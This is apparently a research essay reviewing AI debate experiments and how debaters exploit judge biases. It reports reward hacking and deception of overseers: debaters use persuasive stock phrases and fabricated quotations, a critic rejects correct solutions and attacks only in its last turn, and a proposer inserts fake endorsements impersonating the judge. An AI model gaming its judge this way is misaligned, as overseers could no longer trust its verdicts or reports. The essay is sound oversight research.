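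The return to 73 percent assumes that the style doesn't displace any evidence. Under a word limit, however, padding takes space that evidence could have used. If the style halves the truth advantage to 0.5, accuracy with both sides using it is 62 percent. The honest debater would adopt it anyway, because staying plain against a stylish liar would win only 38 percent of debates. It would have a reason to stop only if losing the evidence reduced its advantage by more than the 1.5 that the style adds. Rewarding each debater for winning can therefore make the judge less accurate than if both wrote plainly.

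The form of the equation comes from the statistics of pairwise comparison. Chatbot leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference in strength between the contestants, and some add a term for the difference in style. *RSI Arena* (2026), which ranks models by people's votes, estimated the weight per standard deviation of difference in answer length as 0.17 in one stage of voting and 0.39 in another, though the 95 percent interval for the lower figure includes zero. At 0.39, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one wins about 60 percent of the votes. The position term has a precedent in sports models that give the home team a bonus. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) extends this approach to other circumstances, such as the order of presentation.

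By that standard, a style worth 1.5 is very strong. A debater might reach it by combining several cues or by facing a more susceptible judge, but I didn't base the number on such a case. I chose it to make the arithmetic easy to see. The style also does less damage when the question is clearer. With a truth advantage of 3, the same style used by the liar alone lowers accuracy from 95 to 82 percent, a much smaller drop than the earlier one from 73 to 38 percent.

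In real data, *t* would include the effect of every cue that nobody measured, as well as the strength of the evidence. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes in a French chatbot arena, likewise warns that its style-adjusted ratings "should not be read as pure skill".

A debater could also raise its reward by finding better evidence. An honest debater's success at this depends on how well it can solve the problem, and a liar can improve its case only so far. At first, a debater can improve its style without these limits. According to Kenton and colleagues, hacking is a problem in general because convincing a language-model judge is often easier than solving the task.

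### Which biases a debater can use

A debater directly controls the length, tone and formatting of its speeches and how it presents its sources. It doesn't need to know what the judge likes, because training reinforces whichever version of a speech earns more reward. A judge can also be biased against a feature. Some recent judges penalize padding, so their rewards would favour short speeches, and a debater could then win by leaving out a step that the judge needed to see.

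Self-preference is a less direct way to win, because a debater can change how its speech reads but not which model wrote it. If the judge favours familiar phrasing, speeches closer to the judge's own style get slightly higher rewards, and over many updates the debater can drift towards that style.

If the experimenter randomises the order, training can't teach debaters to exploit position bias, because nothing they write affects which slot they get. The bias only adds noise to the reward, but it still makes the judge less accurate. If the favoured slot is worth 1, the judge is right 88 percent of the time when the true side has that slot and 50 percent when the liar has it. The average is 69 percent, four points lower than it would be without the bias.

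A fixed speaking order makes a judge's bias toward the last speaker easier to exploit. If a proposer-critic debate always ends with the critique, a judge with this bias gives the critic an advantage in every debate. The critic can increase that advantage by making claims that a reply would refute. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical study, describes the extreme case, in which every new argument surprises the judge so much that the judge always sides with the most recent speaker.

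In assigned-side debate, the experimenter can remove most of this advantage. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, and then presented the arguments in both orders. They avoided having the debaters take turns within a round because earlier work had found that turn-taking could favour the second speaker.

A debater also chooses what to argue about, so it can exploit errors that have nothing to do with style. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the concern that trained debaters could steer debates towards the questions that human judges get wrong. Judges who err on only 1 percent of the questions they normally meet could still get most debates wrong if most debates end on a question from that 1 percent. In the model, the truth advantage on those questions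 is negative, so even a judge with no weakness for style would pick the liar. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar argument that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### When a shared style cancels

Leaderboards that adjust for style try to estimate what people would prefer if every model wrote in the same style (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). A debate between two copies of one model can nearly meet that condition without adjustment. The copies share their weights and earn the same reward for style, so they should learn the same style together, and their styles stay nearly identical.

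*RSI Arena* measures relative length by dividing the difference between the two lengths by their sum, so 300 words against 100 counts the same as 600 against 200. If a judge responded to length in this way, two debaters could both keep doubling the length of their speeches without changing the verdict.

A consultant has no opponent whose style could offset its own. If a judge accepts 73 percent of right answers and 27 percent of wrong ones when the consultant writes plainly, a style that adds 1.5 to the log-odds of acceptance raises those figures to 92 and 62 percent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied this kind of one-sided training, in which a judge scores an answer without a reference answer, and found that such judges score plausibility instead of correctness. The trained model learns to exploit the wrong answers they accept. Because two debaters' styles can offset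 each other, there is good reason to expect debate to do better here, at least when both debaters have the same job.

Proposers and critics have different jobs, so they can use different tricks, which the judge may weight differently. Suppose the proposer's best style is worth 0.5 and the critic's 1.5, with a truth advantage of 1 as before. When the proposer is right, the log-odds of a correct verdict are 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, and the judge accepts only half of the right answers. When the proposer is wrong, the critic's style favors the correct verdict, so the log-odds are 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the judge rejects 88 percent of the wrong answers.

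Judge accuracy then depends on how often the proposer is right, and a critic with the stronger style does the most harm when the proposer is good. If 60 percent of the proposer's answers are right, the judge's accuracy is 65 percent. If 90 percent are right, accuracy falls to 54 percent, even though the players' tactics and the judge's bias haven't changed.

Kenton and colleagues saw a gap of this kind when they weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic routinely fabricated quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed.

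The effects of style may also fail to cancel out between debaters with identical roles if one of them needs it less. A model might cite real evidence when it defends the truth and invent a source only when it has nothing else to offer. The debater defending the false answer would then invent more sources than its opponent, even though both are the same model. It could also sound more confident, if the model admits its doubts more readily when arguing honestly.

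### The Brown University experiment

The detective-story experiment that Liu and colleagues at Brown University published in October 2026 comes closest to directly measuring how much weight a judge gives to style in a debate, though its judges were human.

The debates were based on four short mysteries. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had blamed most. Each side spoke three times, first to set out the facts, then to make its accusation, and finally to rebut its opponent. Every story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones (four styles, each applied to one side or the other in two versions), for a total of 68 debates.

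The analysis includes 369 of the 400 people who completed the task and excludes the rest, who read implausibly fast or failed a question about the plot. Each person judged one debate without seeing the original story and earned a 50-cent bonus for correctly identifying who accused the culprit.

| Planted style | What the altered side did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
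| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact as the reference point | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used a faulty form of argument, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

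Only the pooled result is statistically significant. The four estimates are all in the same direction, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any single style or to rank the styles.

When the first speaker had the planted style, 66.9 percent of judges chose the first speaker's side, and when the second speaker had it, 49.7 percent did. Moving the style from one speaker to the other therefore changed the first speaker's share by about 17 points, and the 8.6 points are half of that change.

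Of the 72 people who judged plain debates, 70.8 percent chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker had the style. On the raw figures, then, the styles helped only second speakers. But with so few people judging plain debates, that percentage could easily be ten points off, and the result may be chance.

Liu and colleagues analysed the verdicts with an equation much like the illustrative one. They estimated a style weight of 0.37 and a first-speaker advantage of 0.45, both in log-odds. This style weight is about a quarter of the 1.5 used above. With a truth advantage of 1, accuracy would fall from 73 to 65 percent if only the liar used the style.

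The truth advantage in these debates was about 0.08, far below 1. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when that debater spoke second, and the truth advantage is the average of the two log-odds. The planted style therefore affected verdicts more than four times as much as being right did. The truth advantage was small partly because the researchers had chosen the most plausible wrong suspect in each story, and the judges knew only what the debaters told them.

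The first speaker's advantage could also come from the stories. The speaking order never changed within a story, and the debater who accused the culprit spoke first in two of the four. If those two mysteries were easier than the others, the figures would show the same advantage even if the judge had no bias toward the first speaker.

The experiment's design limits how far the result applies to debate training. The researchers altered one side's speeches but left the opponent's unchanged, and even the original rebuttals responded to a fixed summary of the other side's claim, not to its wording. Debaters therefore couldn't point out that an opponent was padding its case or offering a false dilemma, which is a large part of an opponent's role. The experiment may overstate how much these styles would help a debater win against an opponent that could respond to them.

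Exposure might not be enough, though. The 88 judges who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else who read an altered debate. But they were no better at finding the culprit: 52 percent were right, compared with 51 percent of the others. Since the style was on the true side about half the time, penalizing it helps in some debates and hurts in others. Some of these judges may also have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

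The way the researchers selected debates probably inflated the effect too. They used only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, and they regenerated the rest. An average attempt at jargon or padding might have a smaller effect. But training also discards what fails to persuade the judge, so the selected examples may be fairly representative of what a trained debater would write. The result also shows that text chosen for its effect on language models can sway people.

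The verbosity condition, which had the largest estimate, is a poor test of length bias as defined here because the longer speeches contained an extra relevant reason. Judging two reasons more convincing than one is not necessarily a mistake.

The experiment suggests that human readers of a debate give some weight to style. But the debaters were told to use these styles and had no training, so the experiment can't show whether a reward would lead debaters to discover the same styles.

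### Arguments that defeat an unbiased judge

In all these cases the honest debater can, in principle, show the judge what is wrong with the liar's argument. *Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano on debates between people about physics problems, describes a strategy that prevents this. An obfuscated argument breaks a false claim into many steps, a few of which are wrong, and neither debater can tell which ones. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't point to the flaw.

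Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long. The honest debater argues that it has prime factors, using a test that can establish this without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and replies that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but a debater who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the dishonest argument looks so unlike the honest one. They found the two kinds of argument much harder to tell apart in the physics versions.

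A debater can build such an argument with a fairly general method. It picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if its answer were wrong. It assumes the claim, argues from it, and defends it with further claims chosen in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has assumed so many false claims that it can derive any conclusion it wants from them.

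Checking individual steps doesn't help much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge checks 20 at random, it has a 2 percent chance of finding the error. The flawed argument therefore usually passes, just as an honest one of the same length would. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater calls sound and the other insists must contain a mistake somewhere. In the model, obfuscation pushes the truth advantage towards zero, so accuracy approaches 50 percent even if the judge gives no weight to style or position.

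A long, technical speech could win because of the judge's bias or because its argument is obfuscated, and the opponent's reply is better evidence of which happened than the speech's appearance alone. If the opponent identified the faulty step and the judge still preferred the more impressive speech, bias is the likely explanation. If the opponent could only say that something must be wrong, the argument may have been obfuscated. The 2019 theoretical study also describes an intermediate case, in which an opponent can refute a misleading argument, but only at such length that the judge runs out of patience first.

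Obfuscation also needs a different remedy, a change in the rules of the debate, because making a judge indifferent to style would not address it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one player, the prover, break its argument into smaller claims and that the other, the estimator, give each claim a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither player can locate a flaw, the estimator wins, so a prover gains nothing by hiding an error where nobody can find it. The drawback is that a correct argument also loses if slight changes in the probabilities of its steps would change its conclusion.

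The proof behind this scheme treats human judgement as a source of answers the debate can use. Its guarantee protects the honest player from an argument too hard to search, but a biased judge could still give the wrong answer to the small question the debate ends on.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained provers and estimators from a one-billion-parameter Llama model on reading-comprehension questions, with a stronger language model checking the final claims. The players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, rather than into honest argument. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, but the model was so small that lack of ability is hard to rule out.

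## What debaters assigned opposite answers learn

Between late 2023 and late 2024, three groups of researchers optimised debaters to win and measured how this affected the judge's accuracy. All three used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and assigned one debater the right answer and the other a tempting wrong answer. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate in two of the studies and had no clear effect in the third. But all three groups helped the judge by checking the debaters' quotations against the text. Some also limited the length of speeches or retrained the judge, partly because simple tricks had worked on early versions of their judges.

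### Selecting arguments for a judge

In their main experiments, Khan and colleagues did not change any model's weights. For each turn, the debater wrote up to 32 versions of its argument. GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, read each version and estimated how likely the debater's answer was to be right, and the highest-scoring version went into the transcript. Because both debaters wrote at the same time, GPT-4-Turbo saw a one-line placeholder instead of the opponent's argument. GPT-4-Turbo was also the main judge, so this selection roughly imitates a debater that has learned which arguments its judge rates highly.

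The researchers built 20 debaters from four models and ranked them in a tournament using the Elo system from chess, which rates skill from wins and losses, without an answer key. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, and the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key. The higher a debater's rating, the more often the judge chose the right answer. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their rating.

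Consultants showed the opposite pattern. Selection helped them more when they defended a wrong answer, so judge accuracy fell as they became more persuasive. The table shows judge accuracy with best-of-16 debaters and consultants.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human result is good evidence against exploitation, because GPT-4-Turbo had picked the arguments and nobody had optimised them for human readers. Accuracy also rose with debater strength when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates. Still, some of the persuasiveness gained through selection was specific to one judge. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 selection ranked fourth of the 20 debaters with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, seventh with Claude 2.1 and eighth with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues think such drops occur because the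 judge is no longer the model that selected the arguments.

Consultancy performed poorly partly because of the judge. According to Arnesen and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the strongest consultants in this study more than 90 percent of the time. A judge that agrees 90 percent of the time and is 54 percent accurate accepts 94 percent of right answers and 86 percent of wrong ones. Since such a judge already accepts most right answers, a more persuasive consultant mostly gets more wrong answers accepted.

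Debate had its own advantage because the models were reluctant to lie. Developers had trained them to be honest, and a debater defending a wrong answer would often concede, which gave the judge the right answer. Khan and colleagues reworked their prompts to make concessions rarer, and they caution that debate may not work as well with deceptive models. Reinforcement learning could remove this advantage, because a debater would get very little reward for conceding.

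### Why the debates had word limits

In early experiments, Khan and colleagues had a second model criticise each draft so that the debater could revise it. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, and the researchers could not tell whether the criticism or the added length had made the difference.

They therefore ran a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words, and ratings rose with length. In the main experiments, they asked debaters for 100 words and rejected drafts shorter than 70 or longer than 150. They let consultants write twice as much per turn so that the judge read about the same amount in both formats.

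Khan and colleagues call this a verbosity bias, but the test does not isolate length bias as defined here. The judge cannot read the story, and a longer speech can include more quotations from it, so some of the preference for length may have been sensible. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to separate from bias. Either way, the cap removes most of the advantage of length, though a debater can still choose what to include.

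The judges also had a position bias. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, and was more than 98 percent confident in the reversed verdict. The researchers therefore had it judge every debate in both orders. They didn't have to rerun the debates, because the debaters wrote simultaneously in each round and their prompts never mentioned whose answer came first.

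Neither rule deals with the other two biases the researchers found. The judges were overconfident, and they sometimes believed quotations that the checking software had flagged as unverified.

### Reinforcement learning at Anthropic

At about the same time, Ansh Radhakrishnan described a reinforcement-learning experiment in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The debater, a version of Claude 2, wrote one argument for each answer, with no rebuttals. The judge assigned each answer a raw score, or logit. Each argument's reward was its answer's score minus the other answer's score.

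Each debater's reward is the judge's log-odds for its assigned answer, so if the judge gives one answer a probability of 73 percent and the other 27 percent, one debater receives about +1 and the other about −1. The reward keeps growing as the judge becomes more certain. Moving the judge from 95 to 99 percent adds more to the reward (1.65) than moving it from 50 to 80 percent (1.39), so a debater gains a lot by making an already convinced judge overconfident.

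Training worked in the sense that later versions of the debater beat earlier ones. Radhakrishnan read roughly 30 debates without knowing which version had written them and thought the arguments had generally improved. But the judge's accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' strength. Radhakrishnan suspected the models were not yet capable enough for such a relationship to appear.

The judge improved when the Anthropic team trained it too. While the debater learned to win, the judge learned to predict the right answers to 1,586 training questions from the debater's arguments. On 500 other questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1 percent to 74.7 percent after 25 steps and 77.7 percent after 50. A control judge trained on the same questions without seeing the arguments stayed at about 67 percent, so the trained judge had become better at reading arguments, not just at guessing answers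 from the questions.

The clearest case of exploitation in the three studies appears in the comments below Radhakrishnan's post. When a reader asked whether the debater had learned to trick the judge, Radhakrishnan replied that in the first experiments, when only the debater was being trained, it had picked up simple stylistic cues that the judge "really liked". For example, when arguing for a wrong answer, it always began by saying that the right answer might look correct "at first glance" but that a closer look supported its own.

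That opening contains no information about the story. If the debater used it only when arguing for wrong answers, the honest side had no matching phrase to offset it. Radhakrishnan does not report how often the phrase appeared or how many verdicts it changed.

Training the judge made the problem go away, probably because a judge trained on correct answers learns to treat a phrase that mostly precedes wrong answers as a sign of one. But this training requires known answers, and debate is meant for questions without them. To test whether the benefit carries over, Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training the debater on a new kind of task.

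### Training against a calibrated judge

Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from 1,611 debates and consultancies until its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right. They then kept the judge fixed while they trained the debater, a much smaller model called Llama 3 8B. The debater first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then went through two rounds of preference learning, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches.

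The fully trained debater beat the imitation-only version in 82.5 percent of matches, where each match covered both sides of a question. When the fully trained debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was four percentage points more accurate than with the imitation-only version, and accuracy improved on both easy and hard questions. Training a consultant in the same way raised its acceptance rate from 36 to about 50 percent but had no detectable effect on judge accuracy. With a corrected judge, persuasive consultants therefore no longer lowered accuracy as they had in the experiments by Khan and colleagues.

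Training raises the judge's accuracy much less than it raises the debater's win rate. When two copies of the debater argue opposite answers, accuracy rises only if training helps the copy defending the right answer more than the copy defending the wrong one. Much of what the debater learned probably helped it defend both kinds of answer. This could be legitimate skill, such as finding the best passage to support either answer. It could also be a style that the judge favours, whose effects cancel out when both copies use it. A rise in accuracy therefore shows that the debater learned something useful, but doesn't rule out that it also learned to exploit the judge.

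### Did the debaters quote more?

One way to tell the two apart is to look at what the speeches contain. The judge cannot read the story, so a verified quotation gives it evidence that a debater cannot make up. The trained debater quoted 96 percent more words than the imitation-only version. The trained consultant quoted 70 percent fewer, although this drop was barely significant because the figures varied so much. Of the material the consultant quoted in its second speech, 98 percent had already appeared in its first.

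The increase in quotation fits the idea that debaters who make empty assertions tend to lose when they face an opponent. But debate training does not always increase quotation, since the amount stayed roughly constant in the Anthropic experiment. A word count also does not measure whether the quotations are relevant.

In one transcript that Arnesen and colleagues published, the question is what a man in a story wanted to ask his girlfriend. One debater argues that he wanted to marry her forever, but uses much of its space to quote a passage in which the man kicks a broken elevator door and looks up a number to complain. The quotation is genuine but has almost no bearing on the question.

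The other debater says in its opening speech that its opponent uses a quotation that is "not found in the text", although it could not yet have seen anything the opponent wrote. It repeats the accusation in its second speech and then quotes the same line itself, in nearly the same words.

The imitation-only debater used its space in the same debate even less well, repeating the same few sentences until its speech was cut short. Preference learning seems to have replaced some of this repetition with quotations, a few of them useful and others padding. The researchers chose the question at random, but one debate is not enough to show how common the padding and the false accusation are.

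### What a second judge can reveal

Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to a second judge, an ordinary GPT-4o that had played no part in training. Better arguments should persuade both judges, but an advantage that comes from exploiting a quirk of one judge should shrink or disappear with the other. Across successive versions of each model, the correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

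The high correlation is evidence against tricks that work only on the training judge, but it can't rule out a bias that both judges share. If both give extra credit for an official-sounding source, a debater that learns to appeal to such sources will win more often with either judge, and the correlation will stay close to 1. The two judges could plausibly share biases because both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 line. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges of quite different kinds can also be vulnerable on the same prompts.

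A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gains. Suppose three successive versions of a debater win 30, 50 and 70 percent of debates before the training judge, and 48, 50 and 52 percent before the second judge. The correlation between the two sets of win rates is exactly 1, although the win rate rose by 40 percentage points before the training judge and only 4 before the second. Comparing the gains directly would show this difference.

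The lower figure for consultants is also ambiguous. Arnesen and colleagues read it as a sign that the consultant learned features that convince only its own judge, and they may well be right. But the consultant's win rate rose by only about 15 points during training, while the debater's rose from 31 to 67 percent. The same amount of random variation produces a lower correlation when there is less real change to detect.

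The best second judge would not share the first judge's biases. The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues came closer to this than another GPT model would. In a smaller experiment, they were less accurate with weaker debaters, which suggests that the strong debaters' advantage did not come only from GPT-4-Turbo's preferences. But people and models did not rank debaters alike. Two weak debaters that were 139 Elo points apart with model judges led to very similar results with human judges.

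### What the opponent contributes

The original case for debate relies on refutation. Arnesen and colleagues tested how much it mattered by comparing debate with three kinds of consultancy:

| Format | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage of debate comes from showing the judge a case for each answer, and letting the debaters reply to each other adds little. Debates with one speech per side, in which nobody could reply, were just as informative to the judge as debates with two. Khan and colleagues likewise found no benefit from extra rounds, and the accuracy of their GPT-3.5-Turbo judge fell significantly after the second round.

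Training against an opponent seems to have taught the model to write more informative speeches, even though it never learned to refute well. In the one-speech format, a debate looks the same to the judge as two consultancies read together, so the only difference is how the models trained. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not significant.

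After the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an audience member asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would also teach them to manipulate. The speaker, one of Arnesen's co-authors, answered that "we have to rely on" the other debater to point out manipulation. But his team had found little evidence that refutation changed verdicts, so if a debater in these experiments had discovered an effective trick, its opponent might not have been able to counter it.

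### Evolving persuasive strategies

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), Reedi, Gaven and colleagues optimised the debaters' prompts instead of their weights. They started with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the prompts competed in debates, the researchers discarded the weaker half of each family, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. As a control, they kept the worst prompts in one family instead. The debaters, the judge and the model that wrote the variations were all Qwen 2.5 models.

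In the run that the researchers plot in detail, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The original deceptive prompts were blunt, such as "You lie" and "You invent data", while later ones told the debater to present itself as the leading authority on the topic and to stress that experts broadly agreed with it. This tactic resembles the scholarly posturing that misled the judges in the tests by Yin and colleagues. The prompt-writer had instructions to stay within each family of strategies, which guaranteed that deceptive prompts would survive but not that they would take the lead.

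Judge accuracy nevertheless increased with a strategy's rating, and the correlation was 0.89 in one experiment. That figure includes the control family, whose strategies the researchers had bred to argue badly, and these weak strategies may account for much of the correlation.

The researchers also compared strategies evolved to win with strategies evolved to help the judge find the right answer. The winning strategies usually lost less accuracy on new questions, by as much as 13.9 percentage points, but the largest difference comes from an experiment with only three training questions and three test questions. With 100 of each, the winning strategies had an advantage of 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, while the truth-seeking strategies led by 1.6 for the middle one. The winning strategies were chosen without the answer key, so they had less opportunity to memorise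 it and should have some advantage on this measure. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can reward deception.

### How much depended on the safeguards

The four studies protected their judges in different ways:

| Study | Optimisation | Quotation check | Length limit | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Best-of-N | Yes | 150 words a turn | Instructed to trust only verified quotations |
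| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning | Yes | None reported | Fixed at first, then trained on right answers |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Preference learning | Yes | Speeches break off at what looks like a fixed maximum | Fine-tuned on human verdicts |
| Reedi and colleagues | Evolved prompts | None described | 150 words a turn | Ordinary model with a short prompt |

The studies differ in too many ways for the table to show which safeguard matters most, but Khan and colleagues tested the quotation check directly. Judge accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, because the debater with the wrong answer could more easily invent a version of the story. Accuracy was much higher when debaters could only quote than when they could both quote and argue. So even when the judge had verified quotations, arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer more than the honest one.

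The check works only if the judge takes its result into account. Khan and colleagues took finished debates and relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified. With their first prompt, the judge gave both kinds almost equal weight. After they rewrote the prompt, the judge's accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were labelled unverified and low when the right side's were.

Even an attentive judge learns from a "verified" mark only that the quoted words are in the story. In one of Radhakrishnan's transcripts, the question is where a character called Dan took a companion. The right answer is a prison, and the story puns on "doing time". The debater arguing for the wrong answer, a time machine factory, gives several verified quotations. The debater arguing for the prison quotes the decisive passage, which mentions a barred door, but the software marked it as unverified. A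 judge that followed its instructions strictly would have trusted the wrong side's evidence more.

All of this evidence comes from questions about a text that the debaters can quote but the judge does not have. Khan and colleagues had earlier tried debate on ten other benchmarks, with no hidden text and the same model as debater and judge. Debate did worse than simpler methods on nine of them. GPT-4 debaters also failed to improve a weaker Claude 2 judge. Those trials involved no training, so they provide little evidence about exploitation, but they do show that the positive results depend heavily on the hidden text. In mathematics, there is usually no source text that software can use to check a debater's claims, and Carro and colleagues note that debaters trained on mathematics did learn to hack a weaker judge.

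## What critics learn when they are paid for rejection

Two 2026 studies used reinforcement learning to train a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems and seem to reach opposite conclusions. In one, which used Qwen models, the critic learned to attack correct solutions, and the judge's verdicts became much less reliable. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic protected the judge from a proposer that otherwise learned to fool it.

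### Unfounded criticism

The Qwen experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, a model with 30 billion parameters, for both players. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems were the harder ones in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The researchers compared four kinds of training:

- consultancy, with a solution and no critique
- a two-turn debate, with a solution and a critique
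- a four-turn debate, in which the proposer answers the critique and the critic then makes a closing statement
- training on the answer key, with no judge

Accuracy on held-out problems rose with all four training methods. Training on the answer key gave the best results and consultancy the worst, with the two debate methods in between, as the researchers had predicted.

However, the judge got worse after about 50 steps of the four-turn debate. Its agreement with the answer key fell sharply, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The share of correct solutions rejected, unlike MCC, doesn't change merely because the proposer gets more answers right.

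The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, usually for being incomplete or falling short of a proof, whether or not anything was wrong with it. In the four-turn debate, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack only in its closing statement, when the proposer had no turn left to respond.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with the 30-billion-parameter model as its own judge, the same decline appeared, but it was slower and less extreme. The four kinds of training also gave similar accuracy, probably because this judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so a critic could add little. Elasky and colleagues found something similar without training. On coding and logic puzzles, a critic helped in three of five pairings, and only where it was better than the judge at classifying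 answers.

The researchers blamed two features of their rules. The critic always gained by getting the solution rejected and had no incentive to be honest, and it always had the last word. They suggested penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a criticism is baseless, and having both players write closing statements at the same time. They had not tested either fix and were unsure whether such fixes would make the rules robust or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

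The published curves come from a single random seed, although the researchers say their other runs looked similar. They also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy ones. Debate's lead is therefore weak evidence that it works better than consultancy. The decline in judging is more convincing because it appeared with both judges and the transcripts show how the critic caused it.

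### How answers can improve while verdicts get worse

A proposer can learn mathematics from a judge that rejects most correct solutions, because training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. This difference can remain even when the judge becomes much less accurate.

Suppose that the judge accepts a correct solution with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. (The judge in the experiment had three possible verdicts, but two are enough here.) The algorithm runs eight debates on each problem and subtracts the proposer's average reward from each individual reward. If a share *q* of the solutions is correct, the average reward is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. After the subtraction, the expected values are

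$$\text{correct: } (1-q)(a-b), \qquad \text{wrong: } -q(a-b).$$

As long as *a* is larger than *b*, training makes correct solutions more likely. A critic that persuades the judge to reject more of everything lowers both numbers, and much of the damage cancels out. Here is an invented example in which 80 percent of solutions are correct:

| | Before the critic learns | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (*a*) | 90% | 30% |
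| Wrong solutions accepted (*b*) | 30% | 5% |
| Judge accuracy | 86% | 43% |
| Judge correlation (MCC) | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Advantage of being right (*a* − *b*) | 60 points | 25 points |

The judge is now wrong more often than right, but a correct solution is still six times as likely to win as a wrong one. Arcadia Alignment similarly notes about its own experiments that the proposer can improve even if the judge does not become more accurate, as long as the judge's verdicts are informative on average.

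The signal does get weaker, though. If the critic wins every debate, *a* and *b* are both zero, and the proposer learns nothing about which answers are right. The judge's decline may also be harmful even while the proposer's accuracy rises, because the proposer might have improved more with a better judge.

Some of the improvement may have had little to do with judging. The researchers capped each piece of text, including the private reasoning, at 768 tokens, or very roughly 500 words. Kenton and colleagues think they did this to make the problems harder for a model that had nearly mastered them. If so, the proposer may partly have learned to fit its working within the limit, which even a poor judge could reward.

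### What the proposer learned without a critic

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Their judge could solve 66.7 percent of the held-out problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

In the first runs, a proposer trained without a critic. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, and its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily. The proposer had learned to write in an authoritative tone, rely on unjustified shortcuts and declare some problems flawed. It also inserted text that impersonated the judge or an opponent, although these runs had no opponent. Impersonation appeared in about 90 percent of solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60 percent.

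In one published example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types from the top of the pile whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the remaining letters. The proposer counted the 128 possible selections from letters 1 to 7 and assumed that letter 9 would always come next. But letter 9 might arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it before lunch. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all the selections gives 704.

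The proposer followed its mistake with several invented endorsements, some attributed to a critic and some to the judge. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted the answer. At one point its explanation put letter 9 last, where the solution had put it first, and did not mention the difference.

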